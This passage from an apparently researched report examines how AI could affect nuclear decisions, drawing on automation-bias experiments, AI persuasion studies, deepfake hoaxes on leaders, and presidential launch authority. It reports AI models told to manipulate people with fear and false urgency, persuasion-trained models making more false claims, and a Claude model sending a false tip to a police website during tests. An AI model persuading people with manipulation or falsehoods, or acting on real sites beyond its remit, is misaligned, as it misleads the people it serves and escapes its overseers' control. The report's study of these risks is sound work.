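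None of the five alarms came from someone trying to deceive the officers. Faults do not adapt to what an officer finds suspicious, and the errors of 1980 and 1983 contained obvious oddities. The officers' record is therefore even weaker evidence of how often people would detect a deliberate deception.

### Whether people still doubt a confident machine

Petrov doubted his computer partly because he knew its weaknesses. A student's survey experiment tested whether people would override an AI system that had earned their trust. Its 113 participants worked through five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

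One group saw only the indicators. The others also saw a risk assessment supposedly from an AI system trained on military material, although the researcher controlled its content. Some of these participants saw sensible assessments in all four practice crises, while the rest saw one that was absurdly high. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked mild, but the AI assessment gave a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended striking first.

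Of the participants who had seen the AI system give only sensible assessments, 31.4% launched a nuclear attack, compared with 8.8% of those without AI advice and 9.1% of those who had seen the system fail. Seeing one failure was enough to restore people's doubts. But these percentages correspond to only about 11, 3 and 4 people.

In the companion test, two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, faced the same crises ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. With AI advice that had always been sensible, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of those nine launches, GPT-3.5's explanation cited dangerous-looking indicators and did not mention the advice. Both models are now old, and ten runs is a small sample. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a second AI system will catch the first one's errors, particularly if it is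 given the first one's conclusions.

The human result also has important limits. About two thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise, and nobody believed a real war depended on their answer. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so participants may have been deferring to any adviser with a good record, not to machines in particular. Real officers would probably take more care, but they would also be under more stress and might have years of good experience with the system, whereas the participants had only four practice rounds.

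In an earlier and much larger study, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore make officers trust a system more without teaching them when to doubt it.

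Over-reliance on machines occurs in war as well as in the laboratory, and operators in combat have accepted wrong outputs. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, notes that the American Patriot air defense system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were involved.

Users learn to ignore a system that fails often, as the guards at Y-12 did with their alarms. But if designers make failures very rare, users get no practice in doubting the system and may accept its first serious error. Showing officers simulated failures during training, as the experiment did, might preserve their doubts without making the real system worse.

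### Whether AI could catch false alarms sooner

Several of the historical errors were of a kind that software could catch. Agahi describes a program that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to help the US Space Force discard false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare a suspected launch with the heat patterns of known missiles, or flag odd readings that point to a broken sensor. A good system might have identified the sunlight that misled the Soviet satellites. It should certainly have detected in June 1980 that the warning messages did not match the sensor data.

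Messmer argues that faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. Officers in 1979 needed six to eight minutes to dismiss a false attack warning, and an American president might have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond to a real attack. Cutting the check to a few seconds would save considerable time without requiring an AI system to advise anyone on whether to go to war.

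The gain would be smaller for alarms like the one in 1995. The Norwegian rocket resembled a Trident in the features that the radars measured, so comparing it with known missiles might have made the false alarm more convincing. Messmer also points out that there is very little data from nuclear crises to train an AI system on, and that a system trained on other crises could misread the signals. Brookings suggests that AI trained on Cold War doctrine might have recommended an American nuclear alert during Able Archer. Nobody can test that claim, and Brookings concedes that a very good system might have advised restraint.

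Extra minutes help most if officers use them to check sources that the AI system has not already processed. If officers have only its assessment to read, they will have longer to think about it but no better way to discover that it is wrong.

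## How persuasive AI systems are in experiments

The supposed AI system in the experiment with fictional North Korean crises only gave a risk estimate and a recommendation, but other researchers have tested language models that argue with people. In conversations lasting minutes, these models have changed people's political opinions, talked them out of correct answers and persuaded them to sign petitions and give away small sums. In writing, the best models now persuade strangers better than expert humans do. But nearly everyone in these experiments was a paid volunteer with little to lose, so the results are only indirect evidence about the people who guard or command nuclear weapons.

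### What a shift of a few points means

In most of the experiments, participants rate their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, chat with a model that argues for one side, and then rate the statement again. A control group chats about something unrelated. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues used a similar method in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), a study of three national elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, people moved roughly two to four points toward the candidate they liked less, and the effect was weaker a month later. The shift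 was small, but larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about ten points.

The number of people who change sides depends on where they started. Suppose 100 people each move four points in the same direction on a scale from 0 to 100. If their opinions are spread evenly across the scale, four people cross the midpoint. If half start within ten points of the midpoint, about ten cross it. If only ten start that close, about two do. A four-point shift could therefore decide a close election but change no one's side in a small group of advisers who all hold firm views.

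### AI against skilled human persuaders

Early experiments compared AI models with ordinary people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 participants hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal details about the participant. When GPT-4 had those details, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without them, GPT-4's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

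In the main experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The rest chatted with a partner, either another person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The human partners earned money when they persuaded the quiz taker.

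| Partner | Wrong answers per 100 when the partner argued for the wrong answer | Wrong answers per 100 when the partner argued for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Paid human | 38 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45 | 18 |

This experiment comes closer than the other persuasion experiments to testing deception about facts. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers gave about 15 more wrong answers per 100, twice the increase caused by a human. They still resisted more often than not. In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, was also better than humans at misleading people but had no clear advantage when it argued for the truth.

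Some comparisons did not favour AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found conflicting results across studies and attributed much of the disagreement to differences in their settings.

A much larger comparison followed in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It covered 18,978 conversations, most of them about national policy, with 6,923 people in Britain. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had each reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their past conversations.

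| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Members of the public who won through a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human message length and speed | about 10 points |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 points |

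The unlimited AI's lead over the best humans looks modest on this scale, but it is larger when measured by how many people changed sides. Of the participants who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

### Where the advantage comes from

The next-to-last row of the table suggests that the AI had an advantage mainly because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all human and AI groups, the number of claims correlated closely with the size of the persuasive effect.

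It is less clear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a long list may be more likely to include an argument that suits the particular listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Whatever the reason, a channel that allows only short messages would remove most of the AI's advantage. Launch crews have an extreme form of this protection because their orders arrive as short coded messages, but an analyst who questions an AI system at length does not have it.

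An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had already found that providing information was the most effective strategy. It tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain, using eight different sets of instructions. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted people's views by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than those given the plain instruction.

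Training models specifically to persuade also made them more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 past conversations to train a second model that predicted how far a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This added an average of 2.3 points to the effect of the freely available models they tested. One small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to about 9, level with a leading commercial model from August 2024. The commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their possible replies varied less. The small model's result means that a group could build a strong persuader without a large budget or a company's permission.

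Personalization, or adapting arguments to the individual listener, has made less difference than many people feared. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average gain of 0.43 points across several methods. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The debate experiment with GPT-4 initially seemed to show a larger benefit, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. After the correction, the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal details was no longer statistically significant.

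These experiments gave the models limited information about each person, such as age, politics and a short statement of their views. An intelligence service could assemble a much fuller file on a foreign leader or a senior officer, and nobody has published a test of how persuasive a model could be with one.

Researchers disagree about whether confident language makes AI more persuasive. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more than people did, and that these words were associated with more successful persuasion. In the comparison with experts, however, the AI used fewer such words than the humans and was still more persuasive.

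### Persuasion and accuracy

Several changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used AI and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims, and rated 81% as accurate. Training for persuasion lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points among the freely available models. The instruction to use facts and evidence lowered it much more for one version of GPT-4o, from 78% to 62%. In the conditions that persuaded best, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

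The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that has to produce many claims runs out of true ones and starts making false ones.

Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. In the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a partner's claims that were false and how strongly participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. If officials are no better at this, their sense of whether a briefing is honest would be little use as a check, and someone would have to compare the briefing's claims with the original reports.

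Such a comparison would still miss a misleading selection of true claims, a danger AIhub also mentions in its account of the 2025 studies. A model may also have more information about one side of a dispute than the other. Vargiu and Nai, in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the election experiments, warn that this can spread inaccuracies unevenly even when a model is told to be truthful. The same could happen in a crisis with a secretive government, without anyone intending to deceive.

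### Petitions, donations and investments

A few studies measured what people did as well as what they thought. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models urged people to sign real petitions on subjects that included nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and give their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, the conversations produced about 20 extra signatures for every 100 people.

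Factual argument about the issue was the most effective way to change opinions, but it had the smallest effect on signing of the eight strategies in that experiment, though it still added 16 signatures per 100 people. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who were already sympathetic. If that pattern holds for leaders, it would be easier for an AI system to push a president who already leans toward a strike into ordering one than to change the mind of a president who opposes it.

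In the same comparison with experts, eighteen professional fundraisers and an AI system each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how people responded to a new request.

Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation. Participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that favoured one option, then made choices about policy, investments or food supplements. On investments, people who had talked to the model were more likely to change their minds and to stake a bonus on their decision. On supplements, talking to the model made no significant difference to whether people gave up part of their bonus for a trial.

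In some of the conversations, the model was told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and false urgency. In others, it was only given a hidden goal and told not to deceive. In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of its replies when it was told to use them and 8.8% when it was told not to deceive. Yet the instructions to manipulate usually made no significant difference to what participants believed or did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, although this may be because the model used them more on people who were already resisting. A calm, well-organized argument may therefore be more dangerous than manipulation that leaders could recognize as pressure.

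### The distance from these experiments to nuclear command

No known public experiment has tested whether an AI system can persuade trained staff to commit a serious breach of the rules. Signing a petition is legal and takes a minute, whereas a crew member who helped with an unauthorized launch would have to abandon years of training, risk prison and get past both a partner and a missing code. The obedience experiments involved more serious acts than signing a petition, but the persuaders were human. A result of 20 extra signatures per 100 people therefore cannot be used to estimate how many officers an AI system could turn disloyal.

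The experiments are more informative about attempts to persuade the president and the people who brief the president. Their job is to form beliefs about uncertain matters, such as what a rival government intends, and they can form a false belief without breaking any rule. The quiz takers were in a similar position. They wanted the right answer and had something to lose, but a partner with more to say led some of them to the wrong one.

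Even here, the experimental conditions differ from a president's in important ways. The participants heard from only one side, while a president usually has advisers who can object. The persuaders and participants were strangers, so an adviser whom the president has trusted for years might do better against an AI system than a champion debater did. Knowing more about the issue may also reduce the AI's advantage a little. In the comparison with experts, its advantage over humans was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But the participants were under no time pressure, and a president in a crisis might have far less opportunity to check a claim.

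According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the election experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them. Someone who reads an AI summary at work does not expect it to argue for anything.

### Whether AI persuasion has a ceiling

Some researchers and commentators expect AI to become far more persuasive than any human. They can point to the debaters, who still did not match the models after eight hours of coaching, and to several known ways of making the models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that combining the best model, instructions, training and personal information would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 in their experiments. They estimated a shift of 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start.

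Larger models should also be more persuasive, but the gains come slowly. In the same study, each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* describes a similar slowdown for messages of about 200 words. Differences in later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

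These gains are steady and start from a level already above the human one, but they do not mean that AI can persuade anyone of anything. In the comparison with experts, even the strongest models failed to persuade about half of their opponents. AI only tied with coached debaters when held to human length and speed, which suggests that its individual arguments were not much better than theirs. That could change if developers train models to persuade in few words, which the experiment did not test.

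The best evidence for a practical limit on AI persuasion comes from a field experiment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion would have changed about one vote in 100 on a basic income proposal, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation would have changed about 21 in 100.

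One reason the hidden persuasion had little effect was that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw it mentioned. But lack of contact doesn't fully explain the result, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring it up were no more persuaded. A passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

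This is reassuring about ordinary chatbots but less so about AI systems used by military staff. An analyst who uses an AI system to follow a rival's forces raises the relevant subject every day and asks for detailed answers, so the system would not have to wait for a chance to persuade them.

Distrust can also limit persuasion, but only under some conditions. In the quiz experiment, Claude's advantage over human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question. Liu and colleagues found that when quiz takers stayed confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments for the wrong one, they later followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Human persuaders saw no such drop. DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that people are harder to persuade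 when they think a model is politically biased.

Yet in the field experiment's open conversation, the chatbot changed people's views even though they could tell it was trying to persuade them. So knowing that an adviser has an agenda may protect people less than catching it in an error. The quiz takers could catch errors because they already knew some of the answers. In a nuclear crisis, it may be days before anyone learns whether a claim about the other side's intentions was true.

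The evidence that strong prior views stop AI persuasion is weaker. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation may have had less effect on people with stronger opinions, but this result depended on how they analysed the data. Other experiments found the largest shifts among people who disagreed at the start, partly because their views had further to shift. None of the views tested resembled a professional duty practised for years.

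The effect weakens more clearly over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. This fading would not help a president who had to decide within minutes. It might help in a long crisis if the leader stopped hearing the argument, but an AI system in daily use could keep repeating it.

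### How companies treat the risk

The leading companies have moved in opposite directions on persuasion. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, originally listed persuasion among the dangers OpenAI would measure before releasing a model. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the list and said it would address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Those measures are better suited to election propaganda than to a mistaken or manipulative AI adviser inside a government.

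Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. It set a threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company then used Akbulut and colleagues' method in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. This is a more direct test than most models receive, but a reassuring result on investments, supplements and public policy would not show that the model could safely advise a military staff.

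The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that helped run several of the largest experiments, has withheld most of the transcripts from the comparison with experts. It did so partly to protect privacy and partly because others could use the transcripts to train more persuasive models.

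## Hoax calls, imitated voices and deceived staff

Outside the laboratory, impostors have reached presidents, ministers and company staff many times, usually without AI and often without much skill. *Playing Telephone* (Walker, 2022) lists twenty successful hoaxes on leaders and other senior politicians since 2003. The victims include presidents of the United States, France, Turkey and Poland. The list covers only successes, so it can't show how often such attempts fail, and it omits the most dangerous hoax on the public record.

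### The call to President Zardari in 2008

On November 28, 2008, two days after gunmen from a Pakistani militant group began attacking Mumbai, Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, took a call from someone who claimed to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee. The caller threatened military action, and Zardari believed the threat. Reuters reported, in a story carried by RFE/RL, that Pakistan's air force spent the next 24 hours on "highest alert" while the military watched for signs of an Indian attack. Pakistani officials appealed to Western capitals to restrain India. They also spoke of scrambling fighter jets, according to The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, an article based on a leaked American cable.

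Those appeals exposed the hoax. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, phoned the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask why he had made the call. In a statement that Outlook India published, Mukherjee said he had made no such call and that India had told Pakistan so. The impostor had also tried to reach Rice, but her officials' checks stopped the call.

Pakistani accounts conflict on whether Zardari's staff verified the call. Dawn, which broke the story, reported that senior staff skipped the usual verification because tension was so high. The next day, Dawn (2008) reported that the information minister, Sherry Rehman, insisted staff had verified and cross-checked the call under an established procedure. Depending on which account is right, staff either skipped the check in a crisis, when they most needed it, or ran it and still accepted an impostor.

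The alert was a mild example of a genuine order obtained by deception, since Pakistan's commanders had the authority to give it. How much the call contributed is less clear, because Pakistan already had reason to fear retaliation for the Mumbai attacks. That fear also made the threat easier to believe, much as a false alarm on a warning screen is more convincing during a crisis.

### A false news story and two prank calls

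Eight years later, on December 23, 2016, another Pakistani leader responded to a false threat, this time from an online article. Defense Minister Khawaja Asif had read that Israel threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria, and he wrote on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too." Israel's Defense Ministry replied that the story was fictitious, according to The Express Tribune's *Khawaja Asif directs nuclear threat at Israel after reading fake news* (2016).

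Asif's mistake led only to an embarrassing public threat. In The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat*, a diplomat faulted Asif for posting it without consulting anyone. A colleague might have noticed that the man in the story, whom Asif's message treated as Israel's current defense minister, had left the post.

In June 2018 the comedian John Melendez reached President Trump aboard Air Force One by posing as Senator Bob Menendez, and Trump believed him. Melendez exposed the hoax by playing the call on his podcast, where he said, "This is how easy it is to infiltrate the administration." Axios' *Prank caller patched through to Trump on Air Force One* (2018) describes White House staff "freaking out" as they tried to work out what had gone wrong. *White House reviewing prank phone call incident* (Palmeri, 2018) reports that an official confirmed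 the call was authentic and that the White House had opened an internal review.

The Polish president, Andrzej Duda, took a hoax call at a much worse moment. On November 15, 2022, a missile killed two men in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border, and for some hours it was unclear whether Russia had struck a NATO country. That night Duda spoke to a man he believed was President Macron of France. A recording lasts seven and a half minutes, according to The Star's *Russian prankster impersonating Macron spoke to Poland's Duda after blast* (2022). The caller was one of Vovan and Lexus, two Russian pranksters who have fooled many of the Kremlin's opponents and deny working for Russian intelligence.

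Notes from Poland (2022) reported that Duda told the caller the missile was Russian-made but that nobody knew who had fired it. He also described his conversations with President Biden and NATO's secretary general, including the possibility that Poland would invoke Article 4, under which NATO members consult about a threat. Duda's office said the caller's manner made him suspicious and he hung up. RTÉ noted that the caller had a thick Russian accent. The pranksters published the recording a week later.

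NATO and Polish leaders concluded that the missile had probably come from Ukrainian air defenses. Duda was careful not to blame Russia during the call, and he seems to have given away information without changing his mind about anything. But he was still forming a view of who had fired the missile, and he thought he was discussing it with an ally. According to Walker, the same pair had already fooled him in July 2020 by impersonating the UN secretary general.

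Walker suggests that leaders overestimate how well they know one another. They meet at summits and may not notice a slightly different voice or choice of words on the phone. Several of the hoaxers on the list were radio presenters, apparently working without government help.

### Imitated voices and faces

AI can remove an accent like the one that might have exposed the false Macron. In September 2024 Senator Ben Cardin, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Ukraine's former foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba. The caller asked whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin ended the call and reported it to the State Department, where officials told him it was a deepfake, according to GZERO Media. The imitation was good, so it was probably the questions that made him suspicious.

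In June 2025 someone used AI to imitate Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in voice and text messages on Signal. The targets included three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. The State Department warned every American embassy and consulate in a July 3 cable, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication. Nobody has shown that any of the targets acted on the messages. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley quoted by ASIS International, said such operations do not take a sophisticated attacker.

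In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video conference with people who appeared to be the firm's chief financial officer and other executives. "Nobody on that call was real except the employee," said Yunus Scheepers, a security manager quoted in *Deepfake attacks surge as criminals target trust, not systems* (Mashabane, 2026). According to the Hong Kong police, the employee suspected fraud at first but stopped doubting after seeing familiar faces on the call. The employee discovered the fraud only by checking with head office after the money had gone.

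The fraud resembled Solomon Asch's experiments, in which everyone in the room except the subject was an actor. The executives' agreement seemed to confirm that the request was proper, but one forger had faked them all.

The sums have since grown. In November 2026 American authorities charged three people with stealing $129 million by imitating executives and lawyers, according to Woollacott's *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (2026). *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (Jamaica Observer, 2026) reports that Mexican police arrested a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán on suspicion of using cloned voices to extort money from judges, governors and employees of the presidency. No court had yet tested the accusations in either case.

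In a Singaporean fraud in May 2026, a businessman lost more than S$4.9 million after joining what he thought was a government meeting about the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, with political leaders on the screen. The fraudsters had him sign a confidentiality agreement, according to SUTD's *Scammers impersonate Prime Minister’s Secretary using deepfake technology and cheats victim* (2026). This sham agreement gave him a reason not to ask anyone else whether the meeting was real. People who work with nuclear secrets are bound by real confidentiality rules, which leave them fewer outsiders to ask.

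### The Baltic security advisers in 2026

The most serious confirmed hoax on officials in 2026 reached security advisers to the presidents of two NATO countries. In May, Deividas Matulionis, chief adviser to Lithuania's president, spoke by phone with someone he took for Rustem Umerov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council. They discussed Ukrainian drones that had strayed into the Baltic states during attacks on Russia. Matulionis knows Umerov personally and later said he had been "almost certain" it was him, according to razomua.media's *AI Voiced Umerov, and an Advisor Believed It*. Vovan and Lexus published the recording on July 1. The Estonian president's security adviser confirmed receiving a similar call.

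Matulionis said that he had disclosed nothing secret and that Lithuania had checked with the Ukrainians after the conversation, according to Nasha Niva's *Lithuanian President's Advisor Falls Victim to Russian Pranksters* (2026). He called the conversation a Russian intelligence operation. The pranksters said he had also discussed coordination problems and buying radars that can detect low-flying objects. Russian outlets then distorted what the Estonian adviser had said, according to Bakaitė's *Kaip provokacija tapo propaganda, o Rusija iškreipė Matulionio kolegos Estijoje žodžius* (2026).

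The evidence that AI produced the voice is weaker than the headlines suggest. It comes mainly from Matulionis, who had an obvious reason to call the imitation very good. Lrytas' *Russian provocateurs deceived Nausėda's advisor* (2026) notes that the pranksters dubbed their recording into Russian, so it does not settle the matter either.

The pair did not always need AI. *Pranked by the Kremlin*, which Res Publica reprinted from an EU project against Russian disinformation, describes a video call in March 2026 with Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah. The pair posed as advisers to the German chancellor and told him that Germany was ready to join a military strike on Iran. One of them wore a false moustache and called himself Adolf. Pahlavi commands no forces, so the false news could not lead to a strike. But the call shows that a listener who wants a claim to be true can believe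 it even when the speaker's disguise is ridiculous.

### Binance and the false police tip

Organized attackers prepare far more carefully than pranksters. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, roughly four times what Bybit had lost the year before. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism reported the same month that the exchange's own investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

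Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post for *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new element in the hack was Binance's own AI tool. Everything else, he argued, could have happened without AI. If Segal is right, an organization that gives an AI system access to its work has in effect taken on another insider, which outsiders can turn against the organization and which interviews and medical evaluations cannot screen.

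An AI system can also misinform officials without an attacker. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information on unsolved murders. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. The company suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

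The tip was marked as spam, so it did no known harm. The company took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to The Business Times. The tip was not skilled persuasion, and nothing suggests it was a deliberate attempt to mislead the police. But a false report can enter an official channel without anyone deciding to send it, and investigators looking for a hostile sender would then find none.

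### Checks on orders and checks on conversations

Leaders' ordinary calls and messages get far looser checks than orders to their forces. To order a nuclear strike from Air Force One in June 2018, President Trump would have had to prove his identity with codes, but Melendez reached him on the same aircraft by using a senator's name. Duda's voice on the telephone would not have been enough to send Polish forces into action, yet he discussed a possible attack on Poland with a stranger who was posing as Macron and did not sound much like him.

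The difference is partly unavoidable. A headquarters and its crews can share secret codes in advance because they belong to one organization and exchange only a few kinds of message. A president has to talk to foreign leaders, legislators and advisers, most of whom share no code with the president's staff, and those conversations can be about anything. A few governments have secure lines to each other, but Walker notes that leaders have become used to ordinary telephones, Zoom and WhatsApp.

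Staff who screen calls also face a form of the always/never tradeoff. On the night of the Przewodów explosion, Duda was taking one call after another from heads of state, and a procedure strict enough to stop every impostor might have delayed a call from the real Macron. Still, in 2008 Rice's officials stopped the same caller who got through to Zardari, so stricter screening was possible during the 2008 crisis, at least for a government with a large staff.

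Better screening would help only against impersonation. It would not have stopped Asif from reading a false article, and it would not stop a real foreign minister from lying on a verified line.

Most of the hoaxes also lasted longer than the few minutes that an American president might have for a decision after a missile warning.

| Who believed it | What exposed it | How long that took |
|---|---|---|
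| President Zardari | Rice telephoned the real minister | Up to about a day |
| Khawaja Asif | The Israeli Defense Ministry denied the story | Up to two days |
| President Trump | The hoaxer published the call | About a day |
| President Duda | His own suspicion, by his office's account | Under eight minutes |
| Arup's employee | A check with head office | Until after the transfers |
| Deividas Matulionis | A check with Ukraine or the published recording | At most two months |

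Only Duda saw through the hoax while it was still going on, and his caller had a strong accent. In most of the other cases, somebody had to check with the person or organization being impersonated. This check is simple and usually works, but it takes time and people need a reason to make it.

### Why none of these hoaxes led to an attack

None of the deceptions led to an attack. Even Zardari, who believed that India was about to strike, seems to have ordered nothing more than an alert. His government looked for other evidence, and the military watched for Indian preparations and apparently saw none that confirmed the threat. Pakistan also had a day to appeal to other governments. A leader will probably want much stronger grounds for starting a war than for answering a friendly question, so a hoax that obtains gossip or money is poor evidence that a similar one could trigger a strike.

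But the record is less reassuring than the number of cases implies. Most of the hoaxers wanted a recording or a payment and had no use for a war. Of the people they reached, only two, Zardari and Asif, held high office in a nuclear-armed state and believed their country faced a military threat. Two cases are too few to show that leaders reliably stop short of an attack. The sample also overrepresents hoaxers who wanted publicity, since pranksters publish their successes and an intelligence service would keep its own secret.

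There is also no public case from 2026 in which an impostor got armed forces to carry out a false order. In the closest case, Japan's defense minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, warned in January that people were posing as him in AI-generated video calls, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Impersonation of Japanese Defense Minister Prompts Warning* (2026). The reports describe fraud against members of the public and do not mention any order to troops.

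In a NATO exercise in late 2025 that tested how AI-generated content affects operational decisions, experienced officers ordered an attack on a fictional region after seeing a deepfake news report. The account comes from Reality Defender, a company that took part in the exercise and sells software for detecting deepfakes, and was reported in Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness*. The company profits from alarming results, and officers in an exercise know that nobody will die. Even so, the deepfake worked by changing what the officers believed about the situation, and they then gave the order themselves.

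## AI advice to commanders and leaders

AI could affect a nuclear decision the way the deepfake affected the NATO officers, by changing what the person in charge believes. In the United States that person is the president. Nobody else has to agree to an order to use nuclear weapons, so a false belief does more damage if the president holds it than if anyone else in the chain of command does.

### Why the president's order needs no consent

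The president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the military. In the summer of 1945, American air commanders in the Pacific had standing permission to drop each atomic bomb as soon as it was ready. On August 10, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that no more be dropped without his express approval. Later presidents kept sole authority partly to deny it to the generals and partly because requiring a second person's approval would take time and give an enemy another person to kill or cut off.

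Officers must refuse an unlawful order. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2017 that a nuclear strike has to pass the same legal tests as any other attack. For example, it must serve a military purpose, and the harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with what the attack would achieve. Kehler said that if he had doubted an order, he would have replied that he was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen next, he said he did not know exactly. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, testified at the same hearing that a president could replace an officer or a defense secretary who resisted.

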